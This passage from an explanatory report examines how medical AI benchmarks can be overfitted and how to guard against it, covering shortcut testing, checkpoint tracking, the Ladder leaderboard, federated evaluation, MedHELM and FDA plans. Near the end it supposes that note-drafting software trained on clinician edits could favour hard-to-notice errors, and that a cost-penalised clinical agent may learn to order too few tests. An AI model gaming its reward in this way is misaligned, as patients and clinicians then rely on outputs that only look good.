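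For images, developers can black out the part that shows the disease and retrain the same network on what remains. Suppose a network has an AUROC of 0.85 on whole chest X-rays and 0.80 on the borders alone, with the lungs covered. A network could then get most of the benchmark score without seeing the lungs. This doesn't prove that the original network uses the borders, and the borders may hold some real evidence, such as the posture of a very ill patient. The test also misses shortcuts within the covered area, including most chest drains.

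### Shortcut testing

Some confounders are also real risk factors. Many diseases are more common in older people, so a model may be right to take age into account. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for such cases, which checks whether a model treats age groups more unequally as its features contain more information about age.

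Researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion on NIH chest X-rays. A second output in each network predicted the patient's age from the same internal features. During training, the researchers multiplied the adjustments from the age output by a chosen number. A positive number made the shared features carry more information about age, and a negative number removed that information. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125.

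For each network, they then used a probe to estimate the patient's age from the features, and took its average error as a measure of how much age information the features contained. They also measured how steeply the network's sensitivity and false-positive rate changed with age. If these rates consistently change more steeply in networks with more age information, the researchers conclude that training produces an age shortcut.

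The researchers also repeated the test on two altered datasets. In one, they dropped patients until those with effusion were on average 11 years older than those without. In the other, they matched the ages.

| Dataset | AUROC | Rank correlation between the probe's error and inequality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original (3-year age gap) | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Biased (11-year age gap) | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Balanced | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

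A larger probe error means less age information, so a negative correlation suggests a shortcut. The method found a strong shortcut in the biased data, a weak one in the original data and none in the balanced data. The biased dataset also gave the highest AUROC, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have preferred the networks that treated age groups least equally.

The experiment also shows why a probe isn't enough. Among networks whose features revealed age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade of age. Those trained on biased data had a disparity of 47%. (Strictly, these are changes in the odds that the network reports an effusion.)

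In a model for skin conditions, Brown and colleagues found a large age disparity for acne, but it was not significantly linked to how much age information the model encoded. They suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients or too few examples of it. But the correlation was −0.18, close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so a weak shortcut remains possible.

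Shortcut testing shows whether a training method tends to produce a shortcut, but it does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. It also requires developers to suspect that the model uses a particular attribute as a shortcut, record that attribute for each patient, and retrain the model many times.

### Searching for groups where the model fails

When developers don't have a specific flaw in mind, they can search the model's errors for patterns. Slice discovery methods group test cases by the model's internal features and rank the groups by error rate. A clinician then looks for what the images in the worst groups have in common, as a radiologist did in finding that the missed pneumothorax cases lacked chest drains.

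The worst of many small groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a model is right for 85% of patients in every group, and the search produces 50 groups of 40 patients. The worst group would score only about 72% on average. Developers therefore have to describe the suspected group in words, find new patients who fit the description and score the model on them. Even then, the search only finds groups with enough correctly labelled patients in the test set.

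### Tracking every checkpoint

The most direct test for harmful tuning is to follow one model through its training:

1. Save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
2. Set aside patients from another hospital and don't use them for any decision about training.
3. Score every checkpoint on both the benchmark and the external patients.
4. Look for the point where the benchmark score keeps rising but the external score levels off or falls.

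Here is an invented example:

| Training step | Benchmark accuracy | External accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 74% | 73% |
| 500 | 80% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 82% |
| 1,500 | 86% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 87% | 79% |

Tuning raises both the benchmark score and the external score up to step 1,000. After that, the benchmark score rises another three points while the external score falls from 82% to 79%, so the later tuning makes the model worse on external data instead of just failing to improve it.

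The number of external patients needed to detect the fall depends on how many of them the two checkpoints disagree about. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the number is roughly

n = 7.85 × c / d²,

where c is the share of patients whom one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that between steps 1,000 and 2,000, 6% of patients change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Then c is 0.09, d is 0.03, and the test needs about 785 patients. If 15% of patients change in either direction, it needs about 1,300. Testing the two checkpoints on different patients would take about 2,700 for each.

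These numbers are for accuracy. To detect a three-point fall in sensitivity, all 785 patients must have the disease. So if 5% of patients have it, the external set needs about 15,700 people.

Measuring the fall from the highest external score exaggerates it, because of the winner's curse. Developers can avoid this by finding the peak with half the external patients and measuring the fall on the other half. If they also use the external scores to decide when to stop training, they need a third hospital to estimate how well the chosen checkpoint works. They should repeat the training with several random seeds.

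A real drop in performance on external data can still have a harmless cause, as ChexReason showed. To check whether only the decision threshold has shifted, researchers can compare AUROCs and reset the threshold using a separate set of external patients. They can also relabel some external cases by the benchmark's rules to check whether the model has merely learned the benchmark's labelling convention.

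Bouaziz and colleagues tracked a model in this way while training it to produce features that don't reveal whether an X-ray came from the NIH or CheXpert dataset. Its AUROC on CheXpert rose at first, then fell as they increased the pressure to hide the source. A developer who saw only the final score could have concluded that the method never worked. But because the pressure changed during training, the fall can't be attributed to training for too long.

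### The Oracle Performance Gap

Checkpoint tracking requires outside patients. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, propose a check that needs only the benchmark. They train one copy of a model on the benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", directly on its test questions. Both then take the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

(oracle's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy.

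With reinforcement learning, the oracle had almost no advantage, even though it had trained on the questions it was tested on. The table shows results for HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions, and MedQA.

| Model and benchmark | Trained on training questions | Trained on test questions | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HeadQA | 67.2% | 67.6% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HeadQA | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% |
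| Qwen2.5-7B, MedQA | 78.6% | 79.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, MedQA | 83.0% | 83.5% | 0.6% |

Chen and colleagues interpret a small gap as a weakness in the benchmark. If the training and test questions are so alike that it makes no difference which ones a model trains on, a good score on the "unseen" test questions is weak evidence of how the model will handle anything different.

The gap could also be small because the model had learned real medical reasoning, in which case seeing the test questions would add little. Or reinforcement learning may be bad at memorising answers. The oracle got about a quarter of the HeadQA questions wrong even after training on them, so its score isn't a true upper limit. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a tenth of the HeadQA training questions produced 90% of the gain from training on all of them. The model may mostly have learned how to work through an exam question,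 which would help equally with either set.

Supervised fine-tuning gave much larger gaps on HeadQA, 25% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger. However, the oracles in that comparison scored the same, to two decimal places, as the same models did before any training. Either training on the test questions didn't help or the published table contains an error, so these gaps are hard to interpret.

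When the gap is small, the test questions therefore can't show how far a model's gains extend beyond the benchmark. Chen and colleagues looked for that limit separately by training two models on 2,000 similar mathematics problems, then testing them on five sets that were progressively less similar. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the closest set and lost 2.5 on the most distant one. The smaller model gained 2.25 and lost 3.75. Each set had only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems, but both models' gains shrank at every step.

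## How can benchmarks be built and used so that tuning does less harm?

Developers need scores to guide their work, but each score also reveals something about the test cases. Benchmark organisers can limit what the scores reveal, and can choose test cases and metrics for which a higher score is more likely to mean better care.

### Limiting what a score reveals

The simplest protection is to keep the test labels secret, and preferably the images too. Organisers can also limit how often a team submits and report its score less precisely. In the earlier log-loss example, a change of 0.00025 in the score revealed which patients had cancer. Rounding to two decimal places would usually hide that change, although contestants could make it larger by submitting more extreme probabilities.

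*The Ladder* controls which results a team sees at all. It works with error rates, so lower is better:

1. The organisers choose a step size, η, such as one percentage point.
2. They calculate each new submission's error rate on the hidden test set.
3. If it is lower than the team's displayed best by more than η, they round it to the nearest multiple of η and display it as the new best. The first submission always counts.
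4. Otherwise, they display the old best again.

Here is an invented run with a step of one point:

| Submission | Error rate on the test set | Needed to change the display | Displayed score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.4% | Any result | 20% |
| 2 | 19.3% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 21.1% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 4 | 18.8% | Below 19% | 19% |
| 5 | 18.2% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 6 | 17.6% | Below 18% | 18% |

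The team can't tell that its second submission was better than its first and its third was worse. The majority-vote attack described earlier needs this information for every submission. Of 100 sets of random answers, only about five on average will beat all the sets before them, so the Ladder would change the displayed score about five times at most, while an ordinary leaderboard would show all 100 scores.

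Blum and Hardt show that an ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the upper limit they prove for the Ladder's error grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only about a quarter.

The guarantee is loose, however. For 100 submissions and 500 test patients, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the displayed error rate is within about 42 percentage points of the true rate. With 10,000 patients, this falls to about 15 points. The Ladder did much better than this bound when Blum and Hardt attacked it themselves. On real submissions to a Kaggle contest, its leaderboard did not differ significantly from Kaggle's, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent,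 so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest.

A participant with several accounts can get around both the Ladder and a submission limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require ten times as many patients. Blum and Hardt suggest a version that compares each entry, whichever account it came from, with the current holder of each place on the leaderboard.

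These measures address only luck and test-set reuse, not shortcuts, which also raise scores on a secret test set. Even with these measures, the highest final score is still subject to the winner's curse. They also work only if someone other than the model's developers holds the labels. MedQA doesn't meet this condition, because anyone can download it with its answers and score as many versions of a model as they like.

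### Sending the models to the hospitals

Organisers can expose many shortcuts by testing models on data from hospitals that supplied no training data, as the sepsis contest did with its hidden third hospital. But privacy laws make it hard to gather patients' scans from many hospitals in one place. Federated evaluation avoids this by sending the models to the hospitals. Each hospital runs them on its own patients' data and returns only the scores and some anonymised information about that data.

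The largest example is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which models outlined aggressive brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. Twenty-four of the institutions had supplied no training data. The organisers used MedPerf, a platform described in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*.

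The models did well on average. At most institutions, the top model's median Dice score was above 0.9, while two human experts outlining the same tumour typically agree at about 0.83. But scores dropped at several institutions, and the top model failed badly on some patients even at institutions that had contributed training data.

The leading models scored similarly at any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital would therefore learn more by testing any of the leading models on its own patients than by comparing their leaderboard ranks.

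Testing models on held-out hospitals measured the problem but did not lead to a solution. The organisers told teams which institution each training scan came from, hoping they would use this to build more robust models, but none of the five teams developed a way to do so. Their best entry came seventh, behind models from an earlier contest whose teams did not have that information.

Labels are also harder to control when they stay at the hospitals. After the contest, one of the organisers looked at the reference outlines for 1,201 patients and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%). In 43 cases, someone had marked blood as active tumour. Excluding the faulty cases hardly changed the results, perhaps because the training data contained similar errors. If so, models could have scored higher by reproducing errors from their training data.

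The main practical burden was staff time. Zenk and colleagues needed several weeks of emails and video calls to get the software running everywhere, and because of technical problems, five institutions could test only some of the models. By comparison, running all 41 models on 100 patients took only 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient.

### When an external test set becomes a target

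Testing a model at an outside hospital is fair only until developers start revising the model in response to its scores there. An external dataset also stops being a fair test, though more slowly, when many research groups publish results on it and later groups copy whatever did best.

Adding more patients from that hospital doesn't solve this. Suppose 20 models differ in general ability, with a standard deviation of one percentage point of accuracy. They also differ in how well they suit each hospital's scanners and label rules, with a standard deviation of two points that is independent from one hospital to the next. Even with unlimited patients from hospital C, the best of the 20 models there would be about 4.2 points above average at C but only 0.8 points above average at hospital D.

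If the organisers instead averaged the scores over ten hospitals, the leading model would score about 2.2 points above average, and 1.6 of those points would carry over to a new hospital. They could also add new hospitals each year and rerun older models there to keep the scores comparable. They should save at least one hospital for a single final test.

Measurements from everyday care can become targets too. *KnowBench* (2026) comes from Knowtex, a company whose software drafts clinical notes. It measures how much work the software saves by comparing each draft with the version the clinician signed. The software scored 97.99% across more than a million patient encounters. The company also uses this measurement to train the software.

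Clinicians' edits are closer to real work than exam questions are. But busy clinicians also make fewer edits if they stop checking the drafts, so training could favour errors that are hard to notice. Knowtex's continuous audit programme might catch such errors if the auditors check notes against what happened in the visit.

### Reporting several scores

A leaderboard that covers many datasets is harder to climb by fitting just one. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) describes a suite of 37 benchmarks in five categories that 29 clinicians helped define. The researchers tested nine language models from 2024 and early 2025. The table shows four of them, with average scores from 0 to 1. A model's win rate is the share of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models that it won across all the benchmarks.

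| | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clinical decision support | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Communicating with patients | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Helping with research | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Administration | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Win rate | 66% | 66% | 58% | 43% |

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini tied for the highest win rate, but a hospital would prefer o3-mini for help with diagnosis and DeepSeek R1 for help with patient messages. GPT-4o had a lower win rate than DeepSeek R1 but slightly higher averages in three of the five categories.

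Scores on different types of task are harder to compare than scores on the same type, because the grading differs. All the models did worst at administration, but this may partly be because those benchmarks require exact answers, while a jury of three language models rated the clinical notes. On a sample of 56 responses, the jury's agreement with clinicians was a modest 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, though clinicians' agreement with each other was only 0.43.

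Some models ranked much lower in medicine than on general leaderboards. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile to the 44th, and GPT-4o from the 80th to the 56th. If the general leaderboards include more weak models, that may explain part of these drops.

Fourteen of MedHELM's 37 datasets are private, and developers can submit a model for the MedHELM team to run on them. This keeps the questions out of training data. It also helps detect contamination, since a model that does much better on public datasets than on similar private ones may have trained on the public ones. However, the private patient data all came from Stanford's health system, so the suite does not cover many hospitals even though it covers many tasks. Fifteen of its 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, and it does not systematically measure calibration.

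*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* recommends reporting scores separately for medically meaningful skills. Organisers could also set minimum standards, such as ranking only models that miss fewer than 5% of emergencies, so that better paperwork couldn't make up for missed emergencies. Even a model that missed none would have to be tested on 59 independent emergencies to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate was below 5%. The ChatGPT Health test described earlier had only four emergency vignettes in its main set.

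### What are benchmarks for?

Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, told Science News that much of the optimism about medical AI was based on exam benchmarks and is now leading people to use these systems on real patients (*Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*).

*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that researchers should use benchmarks only to find promising models and never to justify deployment. It points out that many systems with high accuracy on past records failed in practice, while others with modest scores helped patients. These examples show that a high score is not enough to make a system useful and not always necessary, but they don't show how often benchmark scores are misleading. The paper calls for more prospective studies, which test a system on new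 patients as they arrive.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) is more sympathetic to benchmarks, calling them necessary but not sufficient because they rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice, such as that patients describe their problem clearly in one message. It also argues that some assumptions can't be verified by any benchmark, such as that a proxy outcome matches the real one. Researchers would have to check those with patients.

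Companies also dispute benchmarks when they have a commercial stake in the result. After the study that ranked general-purpose models above its product, OpenEvidence published a critique arguing that the benchmarks were unreliable, partly because of contamination (Kucharski describes the exchange in *Benchmark bickering*). However, physicians had produced the same ranking when they rated answers to private questions.

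The best argument for benchmarks is that they are cheap and quick to repeat. Running a model through MedHELM cost at most $1,850. By the time the MedHELM study came out in January 2026, developers had released successors to all nine models it tested, but anyone could run the new ones through the same suite. A clinical trial takes much longer, so its results may describe a model that is no longer in use.

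Benchmarks can also include more cases of rare emergencies than a trial would. If a condition affects one patient in 1,000, a trial with 5,000 patients would include about five cases, while a benchmark could include 200.

Both papers accept benchmarks as a way to screen models. It is harder to decide what a hospital should do when a trial shows that one version of a model helps patients and the developer then releases a version with higher benchmark scores. If benchmarks can never justify deployment, the hospital needs new clinical evidence before it switches, and may have to keep using the older version for a year or more. But it may get a version that is worse for its patients if it switches because of the scores. One compromise is to run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks without showing its answers to clinicians, and to look closely at the patients for whom the two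 versions give different answers.

### Scoring how an agent reaches its answer

Many newer systems are agents, which carry out a series of steps such as looking up records, ordering tests and choosing a treatment. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, 2026) argues that benchmarks should score an agent's clinical reasoning, the safety of its process and its use of resources as well as its final answer.

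Suppose two agents correctly diagnose a kidney stone. One orders an ultrasound, and the other orders three CT scans and a drug the patient is allergic to. A benchmark that grades only the diagnosis gives them the same score.

The computing and time a system uses matter as well, but a leaderboard of final answers would not show them. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found that agents improved performance modestly but used more than ten times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took more than twice as long.

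These scores could become targets too. An agent that loses points for every test it orders may learn to order too few. To detect this, the benchmark would need to include cases in which an expensive test is the right choice and report missed diagnoses separately from cost.

### What journals and regulators ask for

Reporting standards set out what researchers should disclose. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, covers studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers using it should report performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups, and explain the measures they used, such as calibration. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers using it should describe their datasets and how they divided them. These standards make it easier to see that a model has had no external validation, but they don't require researchers to carry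 it out.

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices, to use data that takes account of the setting where the system will operate. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions and monitor its performance after sale. The original deadline for medical devices was August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it.

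*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices but has had no central way to track how they perform in use. The agency has now commissioned a monitoring system.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets out possible rules but creates no requirements. It drew more than 500 comments (RAPS's *GenAI*). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years.

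The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices treats benchmarks as a first step. Developers would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on skills such as recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty and performing consistently across groups of patients. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a product that sent everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure. The FDA's paper also lists contamination and unrepresentative data among the weaknesses of public benchmarks.

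The next stage would be "clinical confirmation", which, depending on the risk, could involve testing the product on past patients' records, running it in a hospital without showing staff its answers, or conducting a prospective study. After the product goes on sale, its developer might rerun the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of its answers, and watch for declining performance.

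The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products authorised, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

Monitoring catches a drop in a device's performance only after it has affected patients, and detection may take a long time. Suppose a device's sensitivity for a cancer falls from 90% to 80%, and 1% of patients have the cancer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, a hospital would need about 86 confirmed cases, which means monitoring about 8,600 patients. By then the device would have missed about nine more cancers than at 90% sensitivity.

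Rerunning the benchmarks after each update could also let developers tune the product to the test cases. The FDA asks whether independent organisations could hold secret test sets, according to the law firm WSGR. This would help most if the organisations told the developer only whether the product had passed, and regularly replaced the test cases with ones from patients at new hospitals.
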